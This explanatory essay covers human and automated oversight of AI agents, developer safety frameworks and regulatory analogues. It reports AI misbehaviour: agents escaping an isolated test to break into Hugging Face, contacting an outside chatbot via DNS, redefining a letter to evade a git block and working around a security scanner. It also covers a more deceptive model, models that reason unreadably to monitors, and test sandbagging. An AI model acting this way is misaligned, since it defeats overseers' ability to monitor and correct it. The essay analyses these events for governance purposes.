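Anthropic classified 998,481 tool calls made through its public interface. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, 73% seemed to have a person involved, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible, such as an email to a customer. Although that last share is small, an agent that made 500 tool calls a day at that rate would take four irreversible actions daily. People were involved in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler, where oversight would have been hardest to do well.

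All of these numbers come from one company's customers, and Claude assigned the labels. For privacy reasons, nobody could check the labels against the underlying records. Where the researchers could test them, they found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement when there was none, so the true level is probably lower. Some of the riskiest actions may have been tests, and some customers may have had reviewers whom Anthropic couldn't see. Nearly half the calls concerned software, which people can test before they use it, but a lawyer checking a contract drafted by an agent may have to redo most of the work.

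Anthropic concluded that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action, and should ask whether people can monitor the agent and intervene. Anthropic sells agents, so it has a commercial interest in this advice, but the advice is probably right given what the company's testers missed.

### What intervention requires

Someone has to be monitoring an AI system before anyone can intervene. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. According to OpenAI's report, quoted in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), the company's current monitoring system was not running at the time and would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI is judging its own product with hindsight, but if it's right, the safeguard existed and had not been switched on. OpenAI's account of how it runs Codex describes more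 routine preparations: clear limits on what the agent can reach, explicit handling of risky actions, and detailed records of what it did.

The person also needs enough time. Suppose an agent starts issuing wrong refunds of $50 at six a minute, an alarm sounds after ten minutes, and an employee takes another twenty to understand the problem and press stop. The company loses $9,000, some of which a faster employee would have saved. At PocketOS the deletion took nine seconds, so no employee could have stopped it. A stop button is useful only against harm that builds up. When harm happens all at once, the company has to prevent the action or be able to undo it.

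Finally, the person overseeing an AI system must still know how to do the work. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) followed experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. Before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found a precancerous growth in 28% of examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22% of the examinations they did without AI. The doctors were not randomly assigned and other things may have changed, so the study suggests that using AI weakened their skills but does not establish it. An engineer who has stopped writing code may likewise become worse at noticing when an agent's code is wrong, and the company would find that out only when it needed her to catch a mistake.

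### Reading the model's reasoning

Software can monitor an agent constantly, without lapses in attention. The most useful monitors have been those that read the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before it acts. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called this a fragile opportunity for safety. Later that year, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* presented evidence that reading the reasoning can catch far more misbehaviour than watching actions and outputs alone. The related paper *Monitoring Monitorability* rated the leading models of the time as generally but not perfectly monitorable, and more so when they wrote longer chains of thought.

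Chain-of-thought monitoring depends on developers' restraint in shaping the reasoning during training. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, explains that OpenAI rewards its models for results and tries not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, since a model penalized for admitting a bad idea has an incentive to stop admitting it. OpenAI hid the chain of thought of its first reasoning model from users mainly to protect it from this pressure. But developers have other reasons to shape the text. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (January 2026) says that technical and commercial pressures could end the ability to monitor models' reasoning in this way.

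By September, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, reported that the company's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring was "progressively diminishing". He gave three causes. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models have also become better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it, and much better at solving problems without writing anything down. Pachocki thinks these problems may be solvable, but he expects the level of confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress.

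Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. Lindsey's interpretability team now prioritises tools that inspect a model's internal activity directly, including some that translate it into text. Anthropic already bases some of its working monitors on such tools, but the team doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary defence. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), many monitoring techniques are new and nobody understands their limits well.

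Greater capability can itself make a model harder to monitor, which matters for the argument about autonomy. Pachocki describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but Lindsey notes that OpenAI also found Astra's chain of thought less monitorable. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new model misbehaves half as often as the old one, but the share of its misbehaviour that gets past the monitors rises from 10% to 30%. Harm from undetected misbehaviour would then rise by half if the model did the same work as before. The company would also be less sure that misbehaviour had halved, because developers use the same monitors to measure how often a model misbehaves.

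O'Keefe and Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argue that advances in capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise AI systems. Anyone who takes this literally would have to turn down some better models. A company could instead use the model that is harder to monitor for work where a mistake would do little harm, and keep the older one for its live systems until the monitoring improves.

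### When the reviewer stops catching errors

By the review rule, a company should pay for review only if e × d × L is greater than c, where e is the error rate, d is the share of errors the reviewer catches, L is the loss from an error, and c is the cost of review. So far, the product has fallen mainly because better models have lowered e. A fall in d also lowers the product, but it means that reviewers are missing more of the errors, not that models are making fewer.

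Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the software company's changes to its customer database would wipe out data at a cost of $500,000, an average loss of $500 per change without review, and that an engineer's review still costs $60. The human catch rates of 17% and 5% come from Anthropic's test of single commands. An engineer who reads a whole change may well do better, so the table is only an illustration. The costs of the last two arrangements are invented.

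| Arrangement | Cost per change | Expected loss that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer catches 60% | $60 | $200 | $260 |
| Engineer catches 17% | $60 | $415 | $475 |
| Engineer catches 5% | $60 | $475 | $535 |
| No review | $0 | $500 | $500 |
| Automated check catches 89% | $1 | $55 | $56 |
| No review, but a backup the agent can't delete | $10 | $5 | $15 |

Review costs more than it saves once the engineer catches fewer than 12% of the disasters. At 5%, the company would save $35 per change by dismissing her, but only because its safeguard doesn't work. The agent is exactly as dangerous as it was when she caught 60%, so it would be odd to treat the rule as a reason to give it more autonomy.

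Higher stakes can justify paying for a weak reviewer, but they don't make her more effective. Suppose one change in 1,000 would cause a $50 million disaster, and a reviewer paid $60 per change catches 5% of those disasters. She would prevent an average of $2,500 of damage per change, far more than she is paid, but the other $47,500 would remain. A manager who saw her signature on every change might still believe that the problem was under control.

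The rule is misleading here because it compares only review with no review. Removing the agent's ability to delete backups is better than either of those or the automated check. It works even if no one is paying attention, and it depends much less than the automated check does on whether the 89% from Anthropic's test would hold for this company's database. Supporters of the performance view can accept all of this, since it only adds an option to their own calculation.

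Backups don't help with some actions, because the company can't recall an email or easily recover a payment. If an employee has to press the button each time, the company is relying on approvals again. It can still cap the AI's refunds at $50, or hold outgoing messages for an hour so that a monitor has time to flag them. Such limits cause delays. For example, a customer who is owed $80 will have to wait for a person to issue the refund.

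## How AI developers decide what their models may do

By the time the software company caps its agent's refunds, the model's developer has already decided whether to keep training the model, whether its own staff may use it, and whether to sell it. The biggest developers make these decisions under frontier safety frameworks, documents in which a company states what it will require of itself before it trains or releases a model that could contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023.

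### From threshold to safeguard

OpenAI's rules on cyberattacks show the usual steps:

1. OpenAI describes an ability that would make a severe harm possible. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, defines two thresholds. A High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a Critical one could open new routes. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model is Critical for hacking if, with the right tools, it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.
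2. Staff test the model and try to draw out everything it can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists this among the features that developers' policies share, since a half-hearted test would make a dangerous model look safe.
3. If the model crosses a threshold, OpenAI must add safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a High model needs them before release. A Critical model needs them during development too, even if the company never plans to release it.
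4. A group of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends which safeguards are necessary. The company's top management can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.
5. If the safeguards fall short, the model waits.

A higher score adds conditions here but removed one under the review rule, which is consistent because the two rules use different test results. The software company's score of 95 out of 100 is evidence about e, the share of changes that contain an error. A hacking test is evidence about L, the damage one failure or misuse could do. The same improvement can affect both, since a model that is better at finding flaws in code makes fewer mistakes repairing them and can do more harm exploiting them.

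The extra conditions can require a lot of computing power. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that involves tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For its stronger Astra models, it monitors every use of tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use.

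These frameworks deal with catastrophes, though. The software company can't look up in one whether its agent may release its own bug fixes.

### What the revisions changed

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each revised their safety frameworks at least twice or are about to. Google DeepMind published the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
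|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025; rewrite announced August 2026 | 3, September 2025 |
| Main evidence | Regular published risk reports | Tests against High and Critical thresholds | Tests against "critical capability levels" |
| Main check | Company leadership, with outside review of some reports | Safety Advisory Group, management and a board committee | An internal body has to accept a safety case |
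| Allowance for competitors | Promise to delay applies mainly when Anthropic leads the field | May adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without similar safeguards | Treats some safeguards as effective only if the whole industry adopts them |

Anthropic has loosened the most important promise in any AI developer's safety framework. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research centre, describes the company's original commitment to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level. Anthropic applied this system in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. Version 3.0 of the policy, released in February 2026, dropped the general promise to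 pause. Anthropic (2026) explained that the thresholds had proved hard to measure, governments had been slow to act, and one company could not meet the highest security standards alone.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer contains the clearest commitment to which outsiders could hold the company. It now requires instead risk reports, such as the one on Claude Mythos Preview, and a published roadmap of safety goals, which give outsiders more of the company's reasoning to criticise than before.

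OpenAI and Google DeepMind moved in opposite directions on the similar risks of persuasion and manipulation. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework and left it to other policies. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation. It also extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Each change is defensible, but a model that could manipulate people on a large scale would now trigger a formal threshold at Google DeepMind but not at OpenAI.

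### OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI had to apply its rules under pressure in 2026. The main events came within about four months:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's models escape from an isolated test and break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it can't rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra |
| 18 August | It discloses a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning and keeps its largest planned run on hold |
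| 1 September | It classifies Astra as Critical |
| 3 September | It releases GPT-6 Astra |
| 20 September to 1 October | It pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models |
| 28 September | It shelves GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Mid-November | It releases GPT-6.2 Astra |
| 18 November | It publishes its rules for the whole process, from training to release |

The Hugging Face break-in exposed a weakness in any rule that depends on a threshold. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports Pachocki's explanation that OpenAI had left the model unmonitored because it had underestimated what the model could do. If a developer assigns safeguards according to its estimate of a model's abilities, a model it underestimates will have safeguards that are too weak.

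Before Astra, the critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the 2025 version did not specify how OpenAI would respond to a Critical model. The framework only required OpenAI to halt further development until it had set a standard. OpenAI therefore had to write the conditions Astra would need to meet when the model was already approaching the threshold. Many of Astra's training and evaluation jobs stayed paused, while others continued under the strictest new controls. OpenAI released the model 27 days after first announcing that it might be Critical. That is fast for the framework's most dangerous category, although work on the safeguards had begun after the July break-in.

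日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) traces the September pause to an agent that was working on a search task and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The agent used the training environment's DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. Monitoring software noticed within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the job. Under the rule it had announced in August, staff should pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. If this alert was of that kind, OpenAI missed that deadline by roughly two hours. It then paused its most capable models for eleven days and added two independent barriers.

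OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved in testing. Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* attributes the decision to concerns among the company's researchers. Reuters quoted OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. This is probably the year's clearest example of the separate-conditions view in practice, because OpenAI held back a finished model over its behaviour, not a lack of skill.

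GPT-6.2 Astra followed about seven weeks later. OpenAI may have fixed the problem, but a developer can also get past a test by trying enough versions of a model. Suppose a misaligned model has a 10% chance of passing the alignment tests by luck, and a company trains one misaligned version after another. By the seventh, the chance that at least one has passed is 1 − 0.9<sup>7</sup>, or 52%. There is no sign that OpenAI did this, but outsiders would need to know how many versions it tried, and whether it used fresh tests, before they could treat the later pass as strong evidence of alignment.

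### Wider access in stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into three stages. Before a model moves to the next stage, a safety review must cover both the model and its safeguards.

| Stage | What the model may reach | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated computers with no live internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | The internet, company messages, source code and infrastructure | Alignment, automated filters and monitoring |
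| Public release | Customers' tasks and systems | Alignment, automated filters and later investigation of misuse |

OpenAI relies on isolation during research because it doesn't think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. It has its strongest models constantly try to break out of the isolated environment so that staff can find the gaps. Before employees may use a model for ordinary work, the company tests whether it gets around restrictions and replays records of real coding sessions to see how it behaves. A model therefore gains authority as evidence about its conduct accumulates, as a runbook does at Meta.

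OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, also calls for a safety case, or structured written safety argument, before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. At that time OpenAI still described the full version as "an aspirational north star", reasoning that each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody can predict as confidently as engineers predict the behaviour of an aircraft. By November it had introduced safety cases into its process.

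If something goes wrong, a central system can halt the job. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the model's output stops at most 35 seconds after the decision to intervene. Researchers don't have to build a stop function into each program, and the output also stops if Control Room itself fails.

This is a real improvement, but the 35 seconds start only after somebody decides to stop the job. In September, hours passed between the alert and the stop, and a faster switch would have shortened only whatever part of that time came after the decision. The delay also matters more when more agents are running. OpenAI has used 10,000 of them on a single mathematical problem, and at that scale the agents do 97 hours of combined work in 35 seconds.

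### Rules for the model itself

In addition to the frameworks that bind the company, Anthropic has written guidance for Claude on how to treat limits on its own authority. This guidance is part of Claude's constitution, a document Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses in training. Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight during the current period of AI development, though Claude may object and may refuse to take part in something it considers wrong. In turn, Anthropic commits to "aim to give Claude more autonomy as trust increases". The company expects to gradually expand what AI systems may do on their own, but regards giving them irrevocable high-stakes power as a much more serious decision.

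Anthropic's reason is that nobody can yet verify whether a model's values are good. A simple inequality shows why this matters so much. Let g be the probability that the values are good, ℓ the loss when a good model gives way to people who are mistaken, and D the damage when a bad model doesn't give way. Deferring to people is better on average if

(1 − g) × D > g × ℓ

Suppose the loss from a model with bad values acting on its own is 1,000 times the loss from a model with good values deferring to people. The model should then defer until people are more than 99.9% sure its values are good. If the first loss is only ten times the second, 91% is enough. Much of the disagreement between Anthropic and someone like Bentham's Bulldog, who would eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AI, is about these two quantities. A test of skill doesn't change how likely the model's values are to be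 good, and greater skill can increase both losses, so it gives no general reason to defer less.

Anthropic hasn't quantified how much trust Claude would need for a given level of autonomy, and it makes that judgement itself. Training a model on a document also doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it, as Anthropic learned when an agent redefined the letter G to get round a block on "git".

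Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). The company's models would have to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task rather than work around a rule. Under such a code, an agent that couldn't use git should report that and stop.

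Customers would be left with more unfinished work, some of it blocked by rules that nobody meant to apply to it. That seems reasonable for an agent with access to live systems, but harder to justify for one that drafts documentation. Microsoft published the draft in September 2026 and had not yet used it in training. A revised version is supposed to guide development from 2027, so nobody can know yet how well models will follow it.

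### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers have begun to let outsiders check some of this from inside the company. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each covering a defined range of work. They also publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

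The power to ask for a delay could matter more than it seems, because new models arrive every couple of months and a report that comes out three months late may describe a model that customers have stopped using. The effect of redaction depends on what the company removes. Readers lose nothing if it removes a password or a customer's name, but they would lose useful information if it removed the share of activity that the monitors covered.

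Anthropic compared its METR evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Those examiners work for an agency that can fine a bank or restrict its business, whereas METR can only publish what it finds. Publishing still has some effect. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, wrote their own reports, so the public didn't have to rely entirely on OpenAI's. Because METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, it can also apply the same standard to both, which neither rival could credibly do itself.

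### A limit on capability itself

OpenAI has proposed extending the approach of safety frameworks to the whole industry. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman want developers to agree on limits to how intelligent AI becomes, with safeguards in place before each step up. Safety frameworks set thresholds for particular dangers such as hacking, but these limits would apply to AI's general ability compared with people's.

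The suggested measure came from Pachocki a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported. It is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text:

perplexity = e<sup>loss</sup>

A model's loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each fragment that actually came next, and its perplexity is e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the loss. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports figures that OpenAI measures on its own unpublished code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, or a perplexity of 2.7, so it was as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely fragments. Models began solving open mathematical problems when the loss reached about 0.76, a perplexity of 2.1. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist,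 would have developers stop at a first limit until their monitoring of AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone.

Perplexity has some advantages as a tripwire. It changes fairly smoothly as models improve, and developers can measure it after pretraining, the early phase in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. They could therefore stop before the later training that makes the model a skilled agent.

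Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss figures on 4 December but argued that a limit based on loss would be easy to game. Each developer measures loss on its own code, so the figures aren't comparable. Worse, models now gain much of their ability after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, about 0.904, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability. A company at the limit could do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. It could also leave useful material out of pretraining and teach it to the model later.

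An outside evaluator could make perplexity scores comparable by testing every company's models on the same secret text. That wouldn't account for what happens after pretraining, and Kaplan's objection on this point seems decisive against using perplexity as the only measure. Testing the finished model also has problems. On its hardest software tasks, METR could find no upper limit to what Mythos 5 could do, and a model that recognises a test might underperform on purpose. Any workable limit would probably have to combine several measures, which would give the companies more to dispute.

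### Conditions that developers can rewrite

Developers write these conditions, judge whether they have met them, and can change them afterwards. They also lose customers and investors if they wait while a rival doesn't. This can affect even an honest company's decisions, because whether a safeguard "sufficiently" reduces a risk is a matter of judgement, and the people judging know what the company could lose by delaying. The competitor clauses make this pressure part of the rules, although OpenAI promises to announce any relaxation publicly and to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

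Developers can reasonably reply that they wrote the early frameworks before anyone had seen the models in question, so some of the rules were bound to be wrong. OpenAI's changes since July have mostly made its conditions stricter, and a ban on revisions would have prevented those changes too. Anthropic's argument about competition also has some merit. A careful developer that stops alone may only let a less careful one take the lead, though every developer, including the least careful, can make this argument at the same time.

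The best evidence that the conditions have some effect is that they have cost the companies time:

- OpenAI paused some or all of its most advanced training twice in two months, and Altman and Brockman wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost".
- It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.
- OpenAI also paused internal use of a model built for long tasks, after incidents such as one in which it deliberately worked around a security scanner. Each step had looked acceptable alone.
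- The chair of the board's safety committee, Zico Kolter, testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, cites this as limited evidence that the committee is trying to do its job.

Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that OpenAI staggered access to GPT-5.6 in June at the US government's request, so the delay is not evidence of how the company's own rules work.

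Although short, the delays on the list are enough to reject the idea that the frameworks are only for show. One training pause lasted about two weeks and the other eleven days, and customers had a replacement for GPT-6.1 within two months. A good condition should produce only a short delay if the developer can fix the fault quickly. But a short delay doesn't show what the same company would do if the fix took two years and a competitor had already released a similar model.

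OpenAI's proposals suggest that it doesn't want to rely on voluntary restraint in that situation. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks for agreements among developers, together with government measures to change their incentives and help monitor what they do.

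## How regulators of driving, medicine and AI agents set conditions beyond performance

A robotaxi company can't rewrite the terms of its permit the way a developer can rewrite conditions it sets for itself. Well before today's AI models existed, regulators of cars and medical devices were deciding how much autonomy to allow, and they have usually required more than good results. General-purpose AI agents face fewer rules, and most of those are voluntary or not yet in force.

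### Testing the car and the company

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets separate requirements for a self-driving car and for the company behind it. A car passes the self-driving test if it can drive safely and legally without a person watching the road in case they need to take over. The government applies the test to particular places and circumstances, so the same car might pass on motorways and fail in city centres.

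Both Houses of Parliament must approve the government's safety principles before it can authorise any self-driving car. The principles must aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads in Great Britain overall. That is a higher standard than matching the average driver. Suppose careful and competent drivers have half as many injury crashes per mile as the average. A car 10% safer than average, which RAND's modelling supported allowing on the road, would then fail in Britain. Waymo's cars would pass comfortably if they maintained their 82% reduction in injury crashes there. However, the Act doesn't give a number, and crash statistics don't identify which drivers are careful and competent.

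A good crash record also can't show what will happen if the company goes bankrupt and leaves thousands of cars on the road with nobody to repair their software. The Act therefore requires every car to have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company responsible for making sure that the car continues to pass the test. The government has to set rules designed to ensure that this company is of good repute, has sound finances and can do the job. If nobody in the car is in charge of it, the government can also require a licensed operator, who must detect and deal with problems during the journey.

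The government can suspend an authorisation while it investigates a suspected traffic offence, even if there has been no crash. Companies commit a crime if they give false safety information or fail to provide required information. The maximum sentence is 14 years in prison if the missing information would have revealed a higher risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone. The government may also require a company to nominate a person responsible for its information. If the company commits the offence, that person is also guilty unless they took all reasonable precautions.

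Under an older law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays people injured by a self-driving car and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. Injured people therefore don't have to trace the fault in the software themselves.

Britain hasn't yet tried most of this. The part of the 2024 Act that sets up the scheme was not yet in force in June 2026, and Gardner (2026), writing for the law firm Shoosmiths, noted in January that the transport department was still collecting evidence on how to approve and authorise cars. The government aims to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027. Until then, the Act is evidence of what Parliament considered necessary, but not of how well it works.

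### Cruise's permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing self-driving cars with a safety driver, testing them without one, and offering them to the public. A company that wants to charge passengers also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission, which has its own stages. Test results help a company advance through these stages, but they aren't enough. For driverless testing, it also needs $5 million in insurance or an equivalent guarantee, a link between the car and a remote operator, and a plan that tells police and firefighters how to deal with an empty car.

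On 10 August 2023 the commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October a Cruise car dragged the injured woman described earlier. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and public service 22 days later, but let it keep its permit to test with a safety driver.

The DMV cited both safety and misrepresentation. It said Cruise had shown its officials video of the collision but not of the dragging, which they learned about from another agency. Cruise insisted that it had played the whole video. In January 2024, a law firm that Cruise had hired concluded that employees had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection and had let it "speak for itself" without mentioning the dragging. Later that year Cruise admitted giving federal investigators a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

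Honest crash reporting matters as much to people who think performance evidence is sufficient as to anyone else. If a company reports two serious crashes and conceals a third, its real rate of serious crashes is 50% higher than the published one, and the regulator can no longer tell whether it concealed others.

California's permit stages didn't prevent the accident, and the commission had expanded Cruise's authority less than eight weeks before it. But the stages gave the DMV an option between ignoring the problem and banning the company. Cruise could have returned to driving with safety drivers and earned the higher permits again. It did resume some supervised driving in other states, but its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

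### An eye test without an eye doctor

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system in the country that could make a diagnosis without a doctor interpreting the result. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can lead to blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software recommends either a visit to an eye specialist or another test in 12 months.

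Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) describe the main trial in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. They enrolled 900 adults with diabetes at ten clinics and compared the software's answers with those of an expert centre, which had better photographs and detailed scans. They could analyse 819 patients:

- 198 patients had more than mild retinopathy, and the software flagged 173 of them. This share, 87%, is its sensitivity.
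- 621 patients didn't, and the software correctly cleared 556 of them. This share, 90%, is its specificity.

The targets were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. Only 198 patients had the disease, so the 95% interval for sensitivity ran from about 82% to 91%, and the true sensitivity could be slightly below the target. The software told 25 people with the disease to come back in a year. The trial measured how often this error occurs, but the FDA had to judge whether that rate was acceptable, given that many people with diabetes never have their eyes examined.

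The FDA limited its permission to roughly what the trial had tested: one model of camera, and adults with diabetes who had no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The software didn't keep learning after release, so the trial remained evidence about the product clinics were using. Suppliers of AI agents replace the underlying model every few months, so they can't offer the same assurance.

The maker, IDx (now Digital Diagnostics), accepted liability for the system's diagnoses when clinics used it as intended, and bought malpractice insurance. Its founder, Michael Abràmoff, reasoned that it's unfair to hold a family doctor responsible for a diagnosis she isn't qualified to make. This is a good answer to the accountability problem, but it came from the company rather than the FDA. The FDA mainly considered safety and effectiveness. It can order a recall if a device turns out to be dangerous, but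 it doesn't decide who compensates a patient whose disease the software missed.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot that lets an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions, a job the law otherwise reserves for licensed professionals. Mello (2026) reports in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* that the system covers 192 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It may not renew controlled substances, start a new drug or change a treatment.

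A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle. The system checks pharmacy records for a more recent prescription and asks her about side effects, other medicines and changes in her health. Then it either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor.

The contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), reduces human review in stages. Doctors review decisions for the first 250 patients before any prescription goes to a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every decision after the prescription is sent, and from then on they review only 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The state also wants evidence of consistent safety before each step. Fortune (2026) gave the first threshold as 250 renewals per drug category, which would be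 a much bigger sample, but the signed contract counts patients in total.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the first five months of results, all from the first stage. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, the doctor asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors supported 97% of the recommendations. The system didn't approve the remaining 28% of requests, and doctors considered 31% of those decisions overly cautious.

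The 97% approval rate overstates how well the system performed. Second doctors saw only the recommendations a first doctor had questioned, so their opinions could raise the rate but never lower it. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, although the state has started an independent review. Doctronic's doctors also judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily have missed a problem it hadn't asked about.

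The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published the state's first update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, about three months after the launch. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and the office didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits. Seven months after the launch, doctors were still reviewing every renewal. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. That might help patients, but some of the early results would no longer apply.

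The stages are short for a system that could become widely used. By the rule of three, 250 patients without a serious error would show only that such errors affect fewer than about 1 patient in 80, and 1,250 patients that they affect fewer than 1 in 400. Doctronic's founders told Fortune that tens of thousands of people in Utah might use the system in its first year. If 20,000 people each used it once and it made a serious error for 1 in 2,000, there would be ten serious errors. The chance that doctors would see none of them is about 60% if they check 5% of renewals, and 35% if they check 10%. Pharmacists, who can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can send it to a doctor, might catch some of the errors that doctors don't see.

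The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objects that human review under such plans becomes "episodic rather than continuous". That is true, but even continuous review can miss many errors, so the state could also test the system and the doctors with planted errors, such as a dangerous drug interaction.

#### Objections from doctors

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had heard about the agreement only afterwards, and 11 of its 14 members called on the state to suspend the pilot. The state declined a day later. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) notes that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal and that officials could change or cancel the pilot at any time. The board is only advisory. Perrone's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that none of the five AI specialists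 who oversee the pilot is a doctor.

The doctors' concern about the drugs had some basis. In its *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy decided against requiring access to each patient's full medical record, partly because the pilot already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory tests. But the memo also proposed requiring recent test results for two blood thinners, an antiplatelet drug and a diuretic, all of which were on the pilot's drug list. It also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. Checking whether doctors agreed with the AI was a poor way to find this problem, which members of the medical and pharmacy boards noticed when they read the list.

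The memo also showed a gap in accountability. The state had agreed not to enforce some professional conduct rules against Doctronic, or against the doctors named on its prescriptions, as long as the company kept to the contract. Patients could still sue, but Doctronic's terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Four months after patients began using the system, the office proposed deleting the first clause and lifting the limit for renewals in the pilot. IDx, by contrast, had volunteered to accept liability for a diagnosis.

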